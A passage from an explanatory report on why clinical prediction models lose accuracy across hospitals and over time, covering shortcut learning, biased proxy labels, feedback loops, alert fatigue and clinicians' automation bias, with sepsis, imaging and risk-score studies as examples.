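Staff would still get more than 100 alerts, but only a third as many would be true. The AUROC would not change, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would not notice the difference.

The model's risk estimates would also be too high. If nothing but the prevalence has changed, a statistician can correct them by multiplying each patient's odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old:

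(0.01 / 0.99) / (0.03 / 0.97) = about 0.33

A patient with an estimated risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. The corrected odds are about 0.08, which is a risk of 7.5%.

Low prevalence limits the PPV of even very accurate systems. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of results from Google's eye-screening software, which had by then screened 600,000 people. For the severe forms of diabetic eye disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. Only 3.7% of the patients with usable photographs had those forms, so the PPV was 50.7%. At a prevalence of 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 21%.

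Prevalence rarely changes alone. Michigan Medicine describes a study of version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. A change in prevalence alone would have left the AUROC the same, so the patients must have differed in other ways. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very ill, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases. But sepsis is rarer at those hospitals, which lowers the PPV, as it did at MetroHealth.

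### When a network recognises the hospital

*Shortcut learning* occurs when a model relies on a feature that correlates with the condition in its training data but has no medical connection to it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained neural networks of a now outdated kind to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both places and on 3,807 from Indiana.

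Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). A program that used no information about the lungs and simply ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined X-rays.

The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined set but 0.815 in Indiana. Much of this apparent drop occurred because the 0.931 was inflated. The network was less able to find pneumonia within a single hospital, with an AUROC of 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone.

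The team then trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, because its style differed between hospitals. But in a sample of NIH images, most regions of the picture were also enough on their own to identify the hospital, so removing the token would not have solved the problem. Differences in scanner settings or image compression may have made those regions recognizable.

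To show that differences in prevalence encouraged the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. About 5% of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH in training | AUROC, new X-rays from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
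| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did in the developers' test, but its performance in Indiana did not improve and apparently got worse. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns in the lower rows is too large to be due to chance.

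A shortcut is a link between x and y that holds in the training hospitals and fails elsewhere. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals can't reveal it, because the link holds for them too. A model built for a single hospital can also learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency X-rays from ward X-rays every time, partly because the departments used different manufacturers' machines. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it.

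Some shortcuts work at every hospital but are useless for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube, so a network may learn to detect tubes instead. It could pass tests at any hospital and still miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

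Accuracy tests can also leave out images that a system can't read. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used an early version of Google's eye-screening software at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses there photographed the retinas of people with diabetes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

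Google had trained its diabetic blindness AI on high-quality images and set it to reject poor ones. In the clinics, nurses often took photographs in bad light and under time pressure, and the software rejected more than a fifth of them. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

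This was a shift in p(x), towards darker and blurrier pictures. Rejecting them was safer than guessing, but patients lost time and had to travel, which a test of accuracy doesn't measure. Beede explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team responded by having eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patient's records, so that only patients who needed an appointment had to travel.

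The software's readings remained accurate in Thailand. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues tested it on 7,651 patients at nine clinics (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 2022). Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and specificity was about 95% for both. But the study excluded anyone whose eyes the nurses could not photograph.

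Unusable images remained common in the later Indian data. Of the 4,537 patients in the sample that Brant and colleagues checked, 596 (13%) had no gradable photograph, and the 97.0% sensitivity applies only to the rest. A clinic planning its staffing needs both numbers, because someone has to examine the patients the software can't assess.

### How large are the losses?

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict death, sepsis and other emergencies in intensive care. Only 84 of the studies (14.7%) included a test at a hospital that had not supplied training data. On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at these outside hospitals (95% interval 0.027 to 0.052). It rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5% of cases and fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5%, with a largest drop of 0.391.

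A loss of 0.037 in AUROC is larger than it looks, because random guessing already scores 0.5. A model that falls from 0.80 to 0.763 loses about an eighth of its advantage over guessing. The average loss could also understate the practical damage. A 2023 preprint of the review, *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, describes a sepsis-prediction contest in which the AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital. Under the contest's own score, which rewarded timely predictions, using the models there was worse than making no predictions.

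The average may not represent hospitals in general either. Two public US datasets, MIMIC and eICU, appeared in 83.3% of the studies with an external test, and MIMIC comes from a single hospital. Developers who test their models at other hospitals may also be the ones who designed them to work there. If so, models without an external test would lose more accuracy when used elsewhere.

Commercial products show similar gaps. A team at Northwell Health in New York pooled independent tests of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The review covered 22 studies with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

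| Epic tool | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.79 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 |
| Sepsis Model | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 |

The averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures, and for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools they were below Epic's whole range. Differences between hospitals are only one possible reason, because the AUROC also depends on which scores the researchers count, as in the Michigan tests. Most of the studies tested first-generation models, but the sepsis model's version 2 also varied between health systems, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

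*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a sepsis model for children also fell short of its vendor's figures. The researchers studied two emergency departments and counted alerts as staff would have received them, at the threshold in use. The vendor may have counted more generously, so the gap may again reflect a change of method as well as a change of hospital. Sepsis occurred in only 0.34% of visits after the alert went live. At that prevalence, even if a model had 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 2% of its alerts would be correct.

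Care nonetheless got faster after the launch. Children with sepsis received their first large dose of fluid nearly 17 minutes sooner. Their average wait for antibiotics fell from 112 minutes to 102, and the share who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, but neither of these two changes was statistically significant. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the alert may not have caused any of these changes.

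### A model that transferred well

Duke's Sepsis Watch is a neural network that re-estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour from vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and medical history. Its training data came from a single university hospital and covered October 2014 to December 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital system in Ohio, in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. The lower rows of the table below come from the study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*.

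| | Akron City | Barberton | Green | Wadsworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 23.9% | 23.1% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
| Average warning, in hours | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

It is unclear whether accuracy held steady or improved, because the preprint gives Duke's own AUROC as 0.882 in the first test and 0.943 on later patients, but as 0.83 in another passage. Whichever figure is used, accuracy does not appear to have fallen seriously in Ohio.

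The result is encouraging, but the study has limits. Duke's own team led it and used stored records, so no one in Ohio acted on the alerts. The researchers kept Duke's definition of sepsis, which removes one common source of disagreement, and excluded patients who met it within an hour of arrival. Including everyone who came to the emergency department also raised the AUROC, as in the tests of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. At the same sensitivity, version 2 had a PPV of 13% to 26%, so the false-alarm burden was similar despite the higher AUROC. However, Valan and colleagues used a stricter rule, which counted an alert as false if sepsis followed more than 12 hours later.

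### Why accuracy changes over time

The conditions a model works under can also change within a single hospital. COVID-19 was an extreme case. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) documented a rise in sepsis alerts during the pandemic.

A change in the mix of patients can produce such a rise even if the hospital has fewer patients. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, 40 of whom have a lung infection. The model flags 40% of those with an infection and 5% of the others, which produces 24 alerts. A month later, the hospital has postponed routine operations and has only 140 patients, but 80 have a lung infection. With the same software and threshold, there are now 35 alerts, and the share of patients with an alert has risen from 12% to 25%.

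These invented figures don't show how many of the extra alerts are false. Severe COVID-19 can damage several organs and meet the definition of sepsis, so some of the extra alerts would be correct. But a patient with COVID-19 may need different treatment from one with a bacterial infection, and a model trained before 2020 had no examples of COVID-19 in its training data.

Routine changes can also affect accuracy. A new scanner changes the images, and a new laboratory test or rule for recording diagnoses changes the data. In the NHS breast-screening study described earlier, the researchers had to reset the software's threshold for newer mammograms. Older models can still work well, as Sepsis Watch did in Ohio during the pandemic. But Valan and colleagues did not examine the waves of infection separately, so they could have missed a temporary drop in accuracy within the two-year average.

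A successful alert can also change the data developers later use to retrain the model. Suppose a patient has a fast pulse and rising lactate, the alert fires, and early antibiotics prevent organ damage. The record then shows a patient with those signs and no sepsis. A model retrained on many such records would underestimate the danger of those signs. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of Sepsis Watch's introduction at Duke, describes such feedback loops as an unsolved problem in updating the model. Hospitals therefore need to monitor a system after installation and can't simply retrain it on the latest records.

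### Do the remedies work?

The easiest remedy is a *local threshold*, which a hospital sets after running the model on its own patients. Hospitals using version 2 of Epic's model needed different thresholds. Local thresholds can still give uneven results. If each Summa department chose a threshold at which 20% of alerts were true, Sepsis Watch would catch 71% of sepsis cases at Barberton but 27% at Green.

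A new threshold changes how many patients a model flags, but not the order in which it ranks them. Correcting the odds for prevalence doesn't change the order either. In the earlier example, prevalence fell to 1% and the PPV to 6%. To bring the PPV back to 16% while still catching 60% of cases, the hospital would need to cut the share of healthy patients flagged from 10% to about 3%. A higher threshold can't do that without missing more cases.

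*Local tuning* means retraining all or part of a model on the hospital's own past patients. This can improve the ranking if the link between signs and disease is different at that hospital. Valan and colleagues describe research by Moor and colleagues in which sepsis models had an AUROC of 0.84 at the hospitals that supplied their training data and 0.76 elsewhere. Retraining on a small sample from the new hospital recovered only part of the loss. Tuned models still produce many false alerts, as Dutta and colleagues found with Epic's model.

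Tuning a model to one hospital takes staff, computing power and enough cases. The two children's emergency departments recorded 741 cases of sepsis in 268,102 visits before their alert went live. At the same rate, a hospital with a tenth as many visits would have about 74 cases, too few to retrain a complex model reliably. A model fitted closely to one hospital can also learn to rely on incidental details of that hospital, such as which scanner the wards use.

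*More varied training data* should make a network less reliant on any one hospital's practices, but the evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In the X-ray study, the network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for networks trained on only one. With 39 cases of pneumonia, that difference could be due to chance. The same experiment shows that when the pooled hospitals have very different rates of disease, a network can improve its predictions by recognising which hospital an image came from. Developers can balance the rates, as Zech and colleagues did in their 5% / 5% training set, but this means leaving out many images.

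Valan and colleagues credit the racial diversity of Duke's patients for Sepsis Watch's similar performance among Black and white patients in Ohio. They may be right, but Sepsis Watch is weak evidence for training on many hospitals, because its developers trained it on only one. Developers should report accuracy separately for each hospital, whatever data they trained on, because pooling hospitals can inflate the AUROC.

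## Do the systems predict what clinicians need to know?

A model can stay accurate at every new hospital and still not predict what clinicians need to know. Developers often train models to predict something that is easy to find in the records, such as cost, when clinicians want to know something else, such as who needs more care. Even a good forecast of who will become seriously ill doesn't show which patients treatment will help. Once doctors act on a forecast, they also change the outcomes that the hospital later uses to judge the model.

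### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A model learns to predict the label in its training data, whatever its developers intended. Developers need an outcome that appears in thousands of records, so they tend to pick one already collected for another reason, as Epic did with billing codes for sepsis.

The best-known example is a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The score was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it was trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

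The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses did not fully explain the gap.

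The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The bias arose because care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues cite other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient, and checking its predictions against actual costs can't reveal the problem.

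The team tested how much the label mattered by training three new models on the same kind of data and changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients with the top 3% of scores from each model.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
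| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients then accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme to save money. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes do not reduce every kind of cost. They work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, so total cost was a doubtful thing to predict even if the aim was to save money.

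The paper's most quoted result, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different exercise, which replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The exercise used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict, so the 46.5% shows the size of the disparity. The table gives a better idea of what a new label can achieve.

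Doctors could also refer patients with lower scores, but their referrals corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation of random selection among people with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Training the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This experiment doesn't show how well the algorithm worked in the versions that hospitals later used.

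*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an organisation that pays for care as using algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management. An academic organisation quoted in the same paper cites several studies of SOFA, the organ-function scale used in Sepsis-3. They found that it predicted deaths inaccurately, in a way likely to divert resources away from Black patients.

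A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too. It rises only when a doctor makes a diagnosis, so someone who rarely sees a doctor may have diabetes that never appears in the data. The count probably understates the needs of people with poor access to care, though less than cost does.

### High risk, little to gain

The patients with the greatest needs may not benefit most from these programmes, even if the label is perfect. Health systems that fill the programmes by risk score assume that they will. Suppose a clinic has 300 patients with heart failure and can offer home visits to 100 of them. A model sorts all 300 into three groups of 100 by their risk of dying within a year.

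| Group | Deaths without visits | Deaths with visits | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Middle | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Lowest risk | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In this invented example, most people in the top group are too ill for a nurse's visit to save them. Those in the middle group often die of problems that a nurse could catch, such as a missed dose. If the clinic gives the places to the patients at highest risk, it prevents two deaths when it could have prevented 12. The model has a respectable AUROC of 0.78, but the AUROC doesn't depend on the last column.

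Risk is sometimes a good guide to benefit. If a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, it lowers a 20% risk by five percentage points and a 4% risk by one. A patient whose risk is very low without treatment may not need the drug, however well it works. But this reasoning depends on knowing the patient's risk without treatment, which most models don't estimate.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, explain why. Developers usually train models on the records of patients who received ordinary care, so a low predicted risk may be low because of that care. In one project, researchers wanted to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Their model rated people with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending such patients home would take away the treatment that had kept their risk low.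 QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide who should take statins, has a similar weakness. Some people in its training data started statins later, so a low score doesn't guarantee a low risk without them.

Adding treatment as an input doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes into PREDICT, a model from New Zealand. The model predicted a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15% if she took blood pressure medicine and 11% if she didn't. The difference is probably due to confounding, because doctors prescribe the medicine to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and is not among the model's inputs. A patient who saw only the two predictions might conclude that she should stop taking the medicine.

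### When a good warning spoils the record

A useful alert helps staff prevent some of the events it predicts. Suppose an alert flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients as likely to go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Without early treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would go into shock. Staff treat all the flagged patients, which prevents 20 of the 40 cases.

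| | Staff ignore the alert | Staff act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shock among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Shock among 900 other patients | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |

Both columns show the same model and the same patients, and the measured accuracy falls only because the alert worked. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) warns that the models linked to the most successful treatments may look the least accurate, and that clinicians may stop trusting them.

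A model can look less accurate than it is when its alerts prevent the cases it predicted, but this can't excuse every poor result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this effect changes how we should interpret results such as the 2021 Michigan test of the Epic Sepsis Model. That test measured a sensitivity of 33%. If the true figure was 60%, the alerts must have prevented about 1,700 cases, or two out of every three the model correctly predicted. No sepsis alert has come close to preventing that share of cases in a trial.

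Retraining on such records can undo the benefit, through the feedback loop that Sepsis Watch's developers described. In the example, the retrained model would estimate a 20% risk of shock for patients like those flagged. If the alert threshold is 30%, these patients no longer trigger it. Staff then stop treating them early, and the number who go into shock returns to 40.

Vaid and colleagues simulated this process in 2023 with the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. The simulation assumed that clinicians acted on the predictions and so prevented some of these events, which changed the data available for later models. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

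- A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining.
- A new model for death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury.
- When the hospital introduced both models together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The second result means that a hospital can have problems even if it doesn't retrain a model. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records used to develop the new model include patients who had dangerous signs but survived. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes Vaid calling this a "model-eat-model world".

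The size of these losses depends on how often clinicians act and how well the treatment works, and a simulation has to assume values for both. Many of the alerts described earlier changed care only a little and would barely affect the records, so the danger is greatest for the alerts that help patients most.

### When a bad forecast confirms itself

A forecast can also come true because doctors respond to a poor outlook by giving less treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. In their hypothetical case, a hospital does not offer ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, developers retrain the model, and it now predicts a 0% chance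 for these patients. Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital has no way of finding out.

van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the standard accuracy check can miss this kind of harm. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people because of its side effects. It decides to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the people it helps. With invented figures for 100 patients in each group, the result might be:

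| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes are further apart. A manager who monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

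The researchers proved a general version of this under simple assumptions. A single yes-or-no feature divides the patients into two groups. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. If the mix of patients stays the same and treatment never lowers the chance of that outcome in either group, the AUROC cannot fall once the hospital starts using the model. When the outcome is survival and everyone used to get a treatment that works, the new policy therefore harms patients without lowering the AUROC, even if the model was highly accurate on past patients.

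In other situations, AUROC falls because patients benefit. If a hospital used to treat no one and now treats the patients at highest risk, successful treatment brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's, as in the septic shock example. So the same change in AUROC can mean benefit or harm, depending on who got treatment before.

Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and their models use many features. The team used no patient data, so it showed that this harm is possible but not how common it is. In its numerical experiments, some policies were harmful even though the AUROC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, and this happened without extreme treatment effects. Doctors also use some forecasts this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment.

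A calibration check at the cancer centre would show that something had changed, because the model would still predict 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 30% now survive. But the check wouldn't identify the cause, and the usual response is to update the model. The updated model would then present 30% as the normal outlook for these patients, even though survival is that low because radiotherapy is being withheld.

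van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, then either treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That goes too far, because patients care about more than one outcome. Suppose radiotherapy does nothing for the survival of people with slow-growing tumours and the centre stops giving it to them. Survival and calibration stay the same, but 100 people avoid the side effects.

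### What the remedies cost

*Choosing the label with clinicians* mainly takes staff time. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that choosing a good label requires deep knowledge of the field, people who can find the right data, and several rounds of testing. Clinicians can explain which decision they face and when they must make it. In the survey described earlier, clinicians would have started antibiotics hours before the point many sepsis models treat as onset. But their advice can't add information that the records lack, and they may disagree about what the model should predict.

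Testing several labels takes little extra work once a developer has the data, and it can expose a bias that no accuracy score would reveal. It also forces someone to decide openly whether a programme exists to save money or to help the sickest people. Every health system that buys a risk score could reasonably ask for such a comparison. The comparison doesn't show whether patients benefit, however, because a better measure of illness is still a measure of risk. It may only partly reflect the result that matters, like the adenomas counted in colonoscopy trials.

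*Trials of decisions* compare patients whose clinicians have the model with patients whose clinicians don't. They measure what happens to the patients, so a misleading AUROC can't distort the result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that randomised trials are the gold standard but note that they are expensive and slow. A trial also gives only an average result for one way of using a model. In the home-visit example, a trial that gave the places to the highest-risk group would show almost no benefit, and the clinic might abandon visits that could have saved people in the middle group.

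*Causal methods* are meant to estimate each patient's risk with and without the treatment. Developers must first specify the treatment and when the decision about it is made. They can then use data from a randomised trial of the treatment, or adjust ordinary records for the reasons that led doctors to treat some patients and not others. One technique gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them, to make the treated and untreated groups comparable.

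Trials often have too few patients to predict how much a treatment will help each individual, and they exclude many of the people doctors see in practice. Ordinary medical records are plentiful, but predictions based on them must adjust for why some patients were treated and others weren't. That adjustment works only if the records contain every important reason, which nobody can confirm from the records alone. Checking the predictions is also harder than calculating an AUROC, because each patient either had the treatment or didn't, and the other outcome is unknown. The effort is easiest to justify when a treatment is scarce or harmful, because giving it to the wrong people then does the most harm.

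Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals make retraining safer by recording when a prediction influenced a patient's care. Hospitals would have to keep these new records for every model in use, and the records will never be complete, because a doctor who treats a patient after an alert might have done so anyway. A hospital could get cleaner data by hiding the alerts for a small random group of patients, but if the alerts work, some of those patients will be worse off.

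## Do clinicians catch the systems' mistakes?

Clinicians catch some of the mistakes, but in experiments they often accept wrong advice, and in practice they leave much good advice unused. Most approvals and purchases of clinical AI nevertheless rest on the assumption that a clinician will review and correct the output. The FDA's exemption for some decision-support software depends on this review, as does the safe use of AI scribes. Review protects patients only if clinicians have time for it, can tell good advice from bad, and keep that skill.

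### Why good advice goes unused

The best evidence from working clinics comes from Kenya, where AI Consult showed a red alert when GPT-4o classified a clinician's decision as wrong or harmful. In a study by Agweyu and colleagues, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

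The panel also judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses (72%) to be unjustified. Clinicians rejected the advice in 232 responses, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. A common problem may therefore have been that clinicians acted on one suggestion and left out another. The panel may also have missed good reasons that a clinician didn't write down, such as a patient's refusal of a test.

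Doctors in the United States also left out good advice from a stronger model. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; extended in 2026), 101 generalist doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than doctors without AI, but they omitted many of its appropriate recommendations and scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' original plans or the model's. However, the scoring rewarded completeness, so doctors lost points for leaving out routine follow-up they thought too obvious to mention.

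*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the AI software's prediction on screen. The prediction was wrong in 120 cases, but the pathologists' final diagnosis was wrong in 460. So in at least 340 cases, a pathologist gave a wrong diagnosis when the software had shown the right one. The software still helped, because pathologists replaced a wrong diagnosis with a correct one 477 times.

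### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is one reason staff ignore good advice. Hospitals often measure it by the *override rate*, the share of alerts that staff dismiss. This can mislead, because the harm comes from dismissing true alerts and the rate also counts false ones. If 84% of alerts are false, as in the example in the first section, staff who dismiss 84% may have made no mistakes.

False alarms from colonoscopy devices can wear down doctors' patience. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites studies with 26 or 27 false alarms per examination, most of them brief. It also reports interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists (doctors who perform colonoscopies). Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, mid-career doctors learned to ignore the false ones, and most late-career doctors switched the device off. Thirteen people are too few to establish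 a general pattern by age, but a doctor who switches the device off gets no benefit from its accuracy.

Extra alerts can reduce the number of patients staff help. The hypothetical system in the first section raised 115 alerts per 1,000 patients, 18 of them true. If staff act on 80% of the alerts, they help about 14 ill patients. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the system might flag 24 ill patients but raise 315 alerts. If the extra alerts tire staff so much that they act on only 40%, they help about 10 ill patients.

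Response rates in real hospitals vary at least as widely. Staff at one health system acknowledged few of their Epic sepsis alerts, while nurses in San Diego answered nearly all of COMPOSER's alerts, which were rare and required a response.

### When clinicians follow wrong advice

The opposite error is automation bias, in which clinicians accept a system's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system would suggest a rating for each mammogram on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

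| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better after a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. The study had no unaided readings for comparison, so some of these errors may have occurred because the mammograms were harder to read. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

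In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme assessed 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often when using the AI.

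False alarms from the AI did not mislead them in the same way. Among 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, which six of the ten readers had marked as suspicious when they worked alone. Only two did when they could see the AI's marks and its scores of 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured them.

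The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong, so the 32-point fall in sensitivity doesn't apply to screening as a whole. Suppose the AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses ten. Going by the study's figures, readers would find about seven of those ten on their own but about four with the AI, or three fewer. If the marks help them find more than three extra cancers among the other 90, they still find more cancers overall. Automation bias can therefore coexist with the higher detection in the Swedish MASAI trial.

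### Wrong advice from language models

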